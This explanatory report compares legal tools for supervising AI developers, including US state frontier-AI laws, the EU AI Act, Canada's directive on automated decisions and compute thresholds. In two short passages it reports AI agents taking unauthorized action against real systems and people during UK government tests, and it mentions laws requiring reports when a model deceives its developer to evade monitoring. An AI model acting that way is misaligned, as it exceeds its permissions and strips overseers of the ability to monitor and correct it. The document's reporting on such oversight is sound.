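# Regulatory tools for overseeing privately developed AI systems

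## Why governments supervise AI companies, and the main tools

AI regulation is the body of law governments use to control how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. One branch covers the private companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which are used in chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, and most of them are in the United States and China. For years they decided for themselves what to test, what to publish and when a model was fit for release. Since 2024 the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have imposed legal duties covering some of those decisions, while the US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements.

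Supervision, as in banking or aviation, means that a public authority monitors a company's conduct whether or not anyone has complained. To supervise an AI company, an authority can require it to publish information, report dangerous events, undergo an independent audit, or ask permission in advance. The authority can also test the company's models itself.

### Developers and deployers

Several organizations are usually involved in an AI product before it reaches the person it affects. For example, a laboratory might train a large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text how to produce its own. A software firm might then pay the laboratory for access and use the model to build a product that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. A hospital might buy that product for its clinics.

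The laboratory is a developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model or builds an AI system. The hospital is a deployer, because it uses an AI system in its own work. The software firm is a developer too, since it builds the note-taking system, although it did not train the model underneath. The patient is neither a developer nor a deployer, has no contract with the laboratory and will probably never hear its name. (American statutes use the verb differently. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to third parties.)

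Where a law places duties along this chain matters a good deal. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed places that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They point out that training fixes what a model can do, and that every system built on the model inherits those capabilities, which nobody can see by inspecting a single application. A hospital inspecting its note-taking software would not discover that the underlying model can also help someone break into a computer network. To catch that, a law has to put duties on the laboratory, though it would still have to bind the hospital to ensure that doctors check the drafted notes.

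According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, California and New York put duties only on developers of frontier models. Both states' laws define these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act covers developers, which it calls "providers", as well as deployers, importers and distributors, according to the law firm Cooley.

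### What the company knows, and who bears the harm

The laboratory in the example knows what data it used, what its testers found, which safeguards failed in trials and what it plans to release next, while an official knows only what the laboratory has chosen to publish. Economists call this an information asymmetry. It weakens any later oversight, because officials need these facts to write sensible rules and to tell whether a company has broken them.

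Gaps in voluntary disclosure were a main reason New York's legislators acted. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, acknowledges in its opening findings that the major developers already voluntarily publish safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. But it adds that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient".

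There is some evidence for the complaint. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. The index counts what firms reported, so it treats a firm that tested without reporting it the same as one that never tested. That makes it a poor measure of how much testing took place, but a fair illustration of how hard it is for outsiders to know whether a firm has tested.

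Testing an AI system can itself cause incidents that outsiders would want to know about. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers each described AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute recorded nineteen such incidents in ten evaluation runs.

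The information gap matters more because AI systems can also harm people who are not the company's customers. A hospital that gets bad notes from a model can complain, demand its money back or buy elsewhere, so the laboratory has a commercial reason to keep it happy. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using the same model has no such leverage over the laboratory. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made the same point when signing his state's law, warning that a few actors could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

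An AI model can affect many people who are not its developer's customers. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Anyone who used those systems had a stake in who got access to the model. No law required the restriction, so the case also counts against the idea that developers ignore people other than their customers. Still, those people were relying on one company's judgement, and its competitors did not have to make the same choice.

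The outsiders may also live in another country. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, and the material may then appear wherever the model is available. Most of the governments affected can neither license nor tax the developer.

How much regulation is worth having remains an open question. An authority that knows less than the company may write clumsy rules, and compliance costs fall on useful products as well as dangerous ones. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings new national security considerations but refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the dispute is therefore over which tool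 to use, because some are far more intrusive than others.

### The five tools

| Tool | When it acts in a model's life | Who does the work | What the authority learns | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: a duty to publish safety practices and test results | At release, and when the company changes its safety framework | The developer | The company's own account, often with redactions | No |
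| Incident reporting: a duty to tell an authority about specified dangerous events | After an event, during internal use or after release | The developer, which has to notice the event | What happened, when, and why it qualifies | No |
| Third-party audit: a check by an outside body of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard | At intervals, such as once a year | An independent auditor, usually at the developer's expense | Whether the company's conduct meets the standard | No, unless a law makes a pass the condition for release |
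| Government testing: officials' own tests of what a model can do or tends to do | Usually shortly before release, sometimes later | Government evaluators, with access from the developer | First-hand results about the model | Only if the authority has a separate power to act on the results |
| Licensing: a duty to obtain permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw | Before training or release, and for as long as the licence runs | The developer applies and the authority decides | Whatever it demands from the applicant | Yes |

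Only licensing can stop a model by itself, but government testing comes close when the testers can also give developers orders. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation and require corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. In the United States, federal testing needs the developer's consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, works under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Executive Order 14409 adds a voluntary scheme for early government access and contains a clause denying that it authorises any mandatory licence or permit.

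Registration requires a company to file information with the authorities but, unlike licensing, does not require their approval. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact details, and neither state's law gives the authorities power to reject a proper filing.

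An audit checks whether a company did what it was required to do, whereas a model evaluation tests what the model can do. A company that follows a weak safety framework could therefore pass its audit even if it has a dangerous model.

Legislators tend to combine tools. By 2028, the Illinois law will require large laboratories to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report (a public document about a model) with each release, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and pay for a yearly audit. The auditor can compare the published account with internal records that the public cannot see. California's legislators relied on disclosure and incident reports without a mandatory audit. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges the limits of transparency, stating that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

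### Before or after harm, by law or by promise

Licensing, disclosure at release and testing before release all apply before anyone comes to harm. An authority can enforce a ban on using AI for fraud only once someone attempts fraud. Incident reporting falls between the two, because the authority learns of an event after it happens but hopes to prevent the next one. All three state laws also require a report when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

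Most of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed tend to act late. Their prohibitions address what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Waiting has the advantage that the authority can deal with actual cases instead of guessing. But it looks much worse for the harms that the state laws target, which start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

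Regulatory tools also differ in whether companies are legally required to comply. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, but these are voluntary, and a company that ignores them breaks no law. In the twenty-jurisdiction survey, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

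Legal requirements and voluntary commitments overlap in practice. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it explains how to meet duties in the AI Act that bind them either way. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. In California, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can then penalise it for breaking its commitments. The law prescribes the topics the framework must cover, but the company largely decides how strict its commitments are, so weaker commitments leave the state less to enforce.

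The American laws took this mild form after California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have imposed requirements on operators of computing clusters and auditors as well as developers. CSIS concludes that states have enacted bills close to existing industry practice but not the strictest ones.

### Supervision and lawsuits

Liability is the older way to hold companies responsible for harm. If the hospital's software leaves an allergy out of the notes and a patient falls ill, the patient can sue, but will generally have to show who was at fault and that the fault caused the illness. With three organisations in the chain, each can blame another, and New York's legislators expressly left large developers free to do so. Lawsuits also deter less as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A supervisor can act before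 anyone is hurt, but it does not compensate victims.

New York and Illinois kept the two systems separate. Private citizens cannot sue over a breach of either state's frontier law, but they keep their rights under other laws. The patient could not sue the laboratory for skipping an audit but could still bring an ordinary injury claim. Other proposals would limit liability in exchange for meeting regulatory requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This bill is separate from the Illinois law described above.

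### The main instruments in early December 2026

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the original RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version closely tracks California's law, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out some differences. Illinois went further and became the first state to require yearly independent audits, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market. Federal law could override all three laws, a process called pre-emption, which the Trump administration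 has sought.

Many published guides predate the EU's current timetable for its AI rules. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and access to essential services. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS reports that these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

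| Instrument | Main content | Status and effective date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reporting | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure, incident reporting and registration | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Cooley; New York State Senate |
| Illinois AISMA (SB 315) | Disclosure, incident reporting, registration and audits | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Dougherty; Illinois General Assembly |
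| EU AI Act | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, and rules for particular uses of AI | In force since 1 August 2024; general-purpose model duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | European Commission; Wilson Sonsini; Cuatrecasas |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access to the most cyber-capable models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them | Signed 2 June 2026; gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme and binds no developer | Federal Register |

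## Rules that cover only government use of algorithms

Government departments used software to sort applications and score people long before chatbots existed, and many governments wrote rules for their own algorithms before writing any for private companies. A cabinet can usually set such rules by instructing its staff, without asking a legislature. The rules bind a department as the deployer of a system. They place few obligations on the developer that built the system and none on a private firm that buys the same product.

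### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is one of the most detailed examples of rules limited to government use of algorithms. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, launched it in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive covers software that makes, or helps an official make, an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.

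Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system can be in scope even if an official signs off every case. The directive covers systems that produce a score, a recommendation or even a summary that an officer sees while deciding, as well as tools that pick job applicants for interview. It does not cover a program that rejects people under 18 because the regulations set that age limit, since the program replaces nobody's judgement.

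Before launching a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a risk questionnaire, and publishes the results. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from level I, for decisions with little or no impact, to level IV, for decisions whose effects are often irreversible. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a level I system can decide cases without a human and needs no expert review. At level IV, at least two qualified experts must review the system, a human must make the final decision, and the Treasury Board must approve the system before it operates. This approval resembles a licence, except that the applicant is part of the same government. Departments must also test for bias before launch and tell people how to challenge a decision. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened the rules on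 transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability.

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It excludes the Armed Forces, national security systems, any system that predates April 2020 and has not changed significantly since, and the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt because of its founding statute. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask an internal review board for an exception. If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board decides what consequences are appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, with no outside regulator involved.

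Canada took more than six years after the launch to publish a list of the AI systems its departments were using. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Register of November 2025 as the first to cover the whole government. The register lists over 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in daily use, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Officials assembled it partly from impact assessments, but also from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The assessments alone evidently did not give a full picture, since much government AI is never used in administrative decisions.

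### Registers and memoranda in the UK and the US

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires much less. Public bodies fill in and publish a template explaining what a tool does, why they use it, what data goes in and where humans are involved, but nobody has to approve the tool. In February 2024, the government made the standard mandatory for central departments through policy rather than statute. It is optional for local councils. Publication was slow, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records online in January 2025.

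In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. Memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. Memorandum M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. Neither memorandum binds states, cities or private companies.

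California relies on an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. A 2023 law, AB 302, required the state's Department of Technology to list every such system that state agencies use or plan to use. The definition covers systems that assist or replace human decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The department surveyed nearly 200 state bodies, and the news outlet CalMatters reported in 2025 that none had declared a high-risk system. Yet California's prisons used software to estimate the risk of reoffending, and its unemployment office had used fraud scores that led it to suspend payments on hundreds of thousands of legitimate claims. An agency could avoid the list by deciding that its tool only informed a human, and the department had little information beyond the agencies' own answers.

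In all these schemes, the department that wants the system usually decides whether the rules apply to it, which is a weakness. Canada's scheme has the best defence against this, since its guide at least rules out the most common excuse, that a human makes the final decision.

### How Canada's private-sector law lapsed

Canada planned to regulate companies separately. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a privacy bill called C-27, would have regulated AI systems used in commercial activities, as the law firm Fasken (2025) explains. It exempted federal government institutions, leaving them to the directive. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, keep records and publish a description of each system.

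AIDA died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and kills all unfinished government bills. AIDA was already in trouble before then. According to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, many people were surprised to find an AI law inside a privacy bill, and the government had not held any significant consultation with industry or civil society first.

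No successor to AIDA has appeared. On 15 June 2026 the government introduced another privacy bill, C-36, which would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set stricter standards for children's data, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). It would also give people rights against automated decision-making and allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue. But the law professor Michael Geist expects it to take effect only in about 2030, as Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports. If Geist is right, federal departments will have lived with rules on automated decisions for ten years before most companies face anything similar from Ottawa. (Quebec is an exception. Its own privacy law already requires firms to tell people when a decision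 about them is fully automated.)

### The Council of Europe's convention

The same division appears in the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state that joins must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by "private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the state declares whether it will apply the treaty's own obligations to those actors or take other measures.

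Under the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry is covered in every member state. If the contractor sells the same software to a bank, coverage depends on what that state has declared. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's handling of public and private use to its origin as an international agreement negotiated within the Council of Europe. Governments that disagreed about regulating companies could all sign it without resolving their disagreement.

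The declarations so far vary. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, whose high-risk rules apply to both public and private users. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, listed only these three declarations as of June 2026, although Canada, the UK and the United States had also signed. Only the EU had ratified by then. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and the EU is not a member.

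### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026, and several of its duties apply only to public bodies. A state or local agency must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. It must not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It also must not identify people from biometric data gathered without consent where that would infringe their rights.

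TRAIGA does bind private companies, but mainly through prohibitions that depend on intent. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of unlawfully discriminating or of inciting people to harm themselves. Showing that a system disadvantages one group does not by itself prove intent. A company that never checks its product for bias will rarely have intended the bias, so the law gives it no reason to check. An earlier bill from the same sponsor would have required private firms to assess the impact of high-risk systems, but legislators dropped that requirement.

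Colorado's AI legislation covers the private sector directly, but the state has scaled it back. The original AI Act, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and never took effect, though many guides still describe it as the law. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while the case continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the duty to take reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date in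 a 20 November comparison of the Colorado and California rules.

Colorado's remaining rules still cover far more private conduct than the Texas law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software processes personal data and its output "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

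Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it fails and how to monitor it. Deployers must notify people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the case, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Small firms are not exempt.

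The law also has gaps. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health-privacy law are exempt from most of it, except as employers. A company does not count as a developer if it has no actual knowledge that its component is part of a scoring system. This could easily apply to an AI laboratory when a software firm builds the laboratory's general-purpose model into a product. The law also excludes a general chatbot if its maker does not market it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use.

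Enforcement may be light as well. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general's office has indicated that it will first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that such a statement is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but its complaint about timing is reasonable, since the final rules were due only shortly before the start date.

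### The case for starting with government

The argument for regulating government first starts from the premise that the state has powers companies lack. It can stop someone's benefits, refuse them entry to the country or investigate them, and that person cannot switch to a competing government.

The state already owes people an explanation. In the United States, the Constitution bars government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process, which usually involves notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Teachers in Houston made a due-process claim when their school district used a vendor's secret formula to score their performance. Employees of a private company could not have brought that claim, but in 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' case go forward because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right.

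The third, practical premise is that a government can give orders to its own departments and see their files. Canada could issue its directive without a vote in Parliament, but AIDA could not become law without one, and Parliament never passed it.

These are good reasons to begin with government but much weaker reasons to leave companies out, and the premises are less secure than they look. The first is convincing at a border but less so in a housing market. If most landlords in a city buy the same screening score, an applicant with a bad score has little choice, however many landlords there are. The third is weakened by the fact that a government that can give its departments orders can also excuse them, as the list of exclusions from Canada's directive suggests. And the plan to deal with companies later can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits, as AIDA did.

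The main objection to rules that cover only government use is that they don't apply when a private buyer uses the same system.

### One product, two buyers

Suppose a vendor sells software that uses a housing applicant's income, debts and eviction history to score the risk of unpaid rent. A city housing office uses the score to rank people for subsidised flats, and a private landlord uses it to reject applicants. One applicant's record mistakenly includes a stranger's eviction, so the housing office and the landlord see the same bad score. The table shows which duties would apply if the sale took place in each jurisdiction.

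| Instrument | City housing office | Private landlord | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | None, because it binds federal departments | None | None directly; contract terms if it also sells to a federal department |
| UK transparency standard | Voluntary for local councils | None | None |
| US OMB memoranda | None, because they bind federal agencies | None | None directly; contract terms if it also sells to a federal agency |
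| California's inventory | None, because it covers state agencies | None | None |
| Texas TRAIGA | No social scoring; no intentional discrimination | No intentional discrimination | No intentional discrimination |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Unclear (see below) | Notice; explanation within 30 days of a refusal; correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable; records for three years | Documentation for the buyer; notice of material updates; records for three years |

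The rules don't cover the landlord except in Colorado and, to a small extent, Texas. They mostly don't cover the city either, because the best-known public-sector rules bind national or state bodies, while much of the government that people deal with is local. Even in Texas, the duty to disclose AI would not help the applicant, because it applies when someone interacts with an AI system and she never interacts with this one.

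Colorado's law may have the opposite problem, covering private businesses but not city governments. It covers decisions about public benefits but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", without specifying whether that includes a city. If it does not, a private landlord will owe an applicant an explanation under this law, but a city office will not.

California will also regulate some private landlords under its privacy law from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only where the software decides without real human involvement. A landlord with forty flats would probably be too small. A large landlord could avoid the rules if a trained manager properly reviewed each application and had the power to overrule the score. In Colorado, neither small size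 nor human review would exempt a landlord if the score still affected the outcome.

### Existing law and the private buyer

Defenders of a government-only approach can reply that ordinary law already covers the landlord, which is partly true in the United States. If the score is based on a report from a tenant-screening company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the landlord to tell a rejected applicant so and to name the company. She can then get the report, find the stranger's eviction and dispute it. The screening company must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports accurate. For this error, the Act works about as well as the new Colorado law. Lenders must also give reasons for refusing credit. Employment law forbids discrimination in hiring whether a manager or a program does it, and a few places have extra rules, such as New York City's audit requirement for hiring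 tools.

A score can be unfair even when each fact behind it is accurate. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, tenants in Massachusetts argued that SafeRent's screening score discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers, because it relied on credit history and did not account for the voucher covering much of the rent. The court allowed part of the case against SafeRent to proceed, even though landlords made the final decisions. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent body validated the model.

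So existing law can apply to a vendor and change a product for all its private customers. But the plaintiffs had to suspect that the score was biased, find lawyers and wait more than two years for a result, while landlords kept using the score. No rule had required anyone to test it for bias beforehand. The lawsuit also relied on a legal theory that is losing official support, under which plaintiffs must show that a practice has discriminatory effects but need not prove intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases lower priority, though private plaintiffs can still bring them.

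Colorado's replacement law can be read as relying on this reply. It replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with a requirement that developers and deployers provide information, and leaves discrimination itself to anti-discrimination law. Where both are at fault, a court divides responsibility between them, and a contract that shifts a company's own liability for discrimination to the other party is generally void. This approach seems sensible where a person can recognise that something has gone wrong, but less so for bias that shows up only across thousands of decisions, since each applicant sees only her own.

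### What purchasing conditions can and cannot change

Governments can also influence private use through what they buy. Canada's directive requires a department that licenses proprietary software for automated decisions to obtain every released version and keep the right to test it or bring in outside auditors when an investigation or court case requires it. The OMB's purchasing memorandum directs US agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and that bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A further memorandum from December 2025, M-26-04, requires agencies that buy large language models to obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and summaries of how the model works.

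Once a vendor has tested its product for bias or written a manual on its limitations, it can share the results or the manual with other customers at almost no cost. If a government housing office insists on a validated score, private landlords may well get the validated version too, because maintaining two products is expensive. This is most likely when governments make up a large share of the market and the condition concerns the product itself. There is little evidence on how often private customers end up with better systems as a result.

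Procurement does much less to control how a private buyer behaves. The city can require the vendor to document the score, but it cannot require the landlord to warn applicants, explain a refusal or let a human reconsider, which are the protections the woman with the wrong eviction record needs most. The right to inspect the software also belongs to the government customer, for its own investigations. Canada's clause requires auditors to protect what they see from unauthorised disclosure, so a department that found a flaw might be unable to warn the landlord.

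Vendors can also refuse the conditions. A company that earns most of its money from private landlords can decline government work, or sell the city a separate version and leave its ordinary product unchanged. A small housing office has little bargaining power against a large supplier. The conditions also last only as long as the government wants them. The December 2025 memorandum largely carries out a presidential order against "woke AI", and its main contract terms concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A later administration could replace those terms without congressional approval.

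Conditions on government purchasing take effect only when a government buys something. They don't apply to a laboratory that has trained a highly capable, dangerous model but so far uses it only for its own research, and they give officials no right to find out that the model exists.

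## Size thresholds and models used only inside the company

A law aimed at private developers could reach such a laboratory, but legislators first have to decide which companies it covers. They want to include the few whose models could do enormous damage and exempt the thousands that build ordinary software. Nobody can measure danger directly, so legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computing used to train a model and, in the United States, the company's revenue as well.

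### The tests in force

California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests: more than 10^26 training operations (single additions or multiplications) and annual revenue above $500 million. A company meets the compute test as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes the company's affiliates, so a wealthy group can't avoid it by placing its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But only companies under common control are affiliates, so a large technology company's minority stake in a start-up would not normally make the two affiliates.

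A frontier developer below the revenue line has lighter duties. It must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each release that covers details such as intended uses and supported languages. Only large developers need a safety framework or have to tell the state about internal use. California's penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, names only large developers, as does the one in the New York State Senate's text, so the smaller developers' duties seem to have little force.

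The EU AI Act sets lower thresholds and treats them as presumptions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the Act presumes, regardless of the developer's revenue, that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

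### Working out the number

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to correct the model's errors takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

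6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

That is 2 percent over the American line. The same model would have crossed the EU's 10^25 line after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

A developer can also estimate the total from its hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 25,000 chips need about 116 days to reach 10^26. Either way, the company can work out before training starts whether a planned run will exceed the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defend the use of compute mainly on the ground that developers can estimate it fairly easily, but concede that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Compute is harder for outsiders to estimate because developers often keep both parameter and token counts secret.

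### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to six invented cases.

| Case | Training compute | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model just below the line (1 trillion active parameters, 16 trillion tokens) | 9.6 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Presumed systemic risk |
| Small model distilled from a large one (8 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens) | 4.8 × 10^23, plus computing used to write its training data | Probably not a frontier model | General-purpose duties only, unless the Commission designates it |
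| Start-up fine-tunes a downloaded 1.02 × 10^26 model on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^20 extra | Start-up probably outside | Start-up outside the model duties |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue sells access to a small model (10 billion parameters, 5 trillion tokens) | 3 × 10^23 | Outside | General-purpose duties only |
| Start-up with no revenue trains a very large model | 1.02 × 10^26 | Lighter duties only | Presumed systemic risk, if it places the model on the EU market |
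| Foreign developer sells access to a very large model | 1.02 × 10^26 | Covered, if it sells in the state | Presumed systemic risk, if it sells in the EU |

A developer that stops at 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion probably loses very little capability, yet the states don't require a transparency report for that model. The developer can't train it much further without crossing the threshold, though, because all three laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. Another 5 × 10^24 operations would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The laws don't count the computing a model uses to work on problems after training. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that this computing can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

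Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, often on text that the large model wrote. The small model can pick up much of the large one's skill at a fraction of the cost. A lawyer could argue that the small model is a modified version of the large one, so the large model's training computing counts toward its total, but the more natural reading of the state laws is that it is a new model with a modest training run of its own. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended act dropped this. The EU counts computing used to generate synthetic training data. If a model with a trillion active parameters writes 1 trillion of the small model's training tokens, that adds about 2 × 10^24 operations, and the small model's total is still only a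 quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

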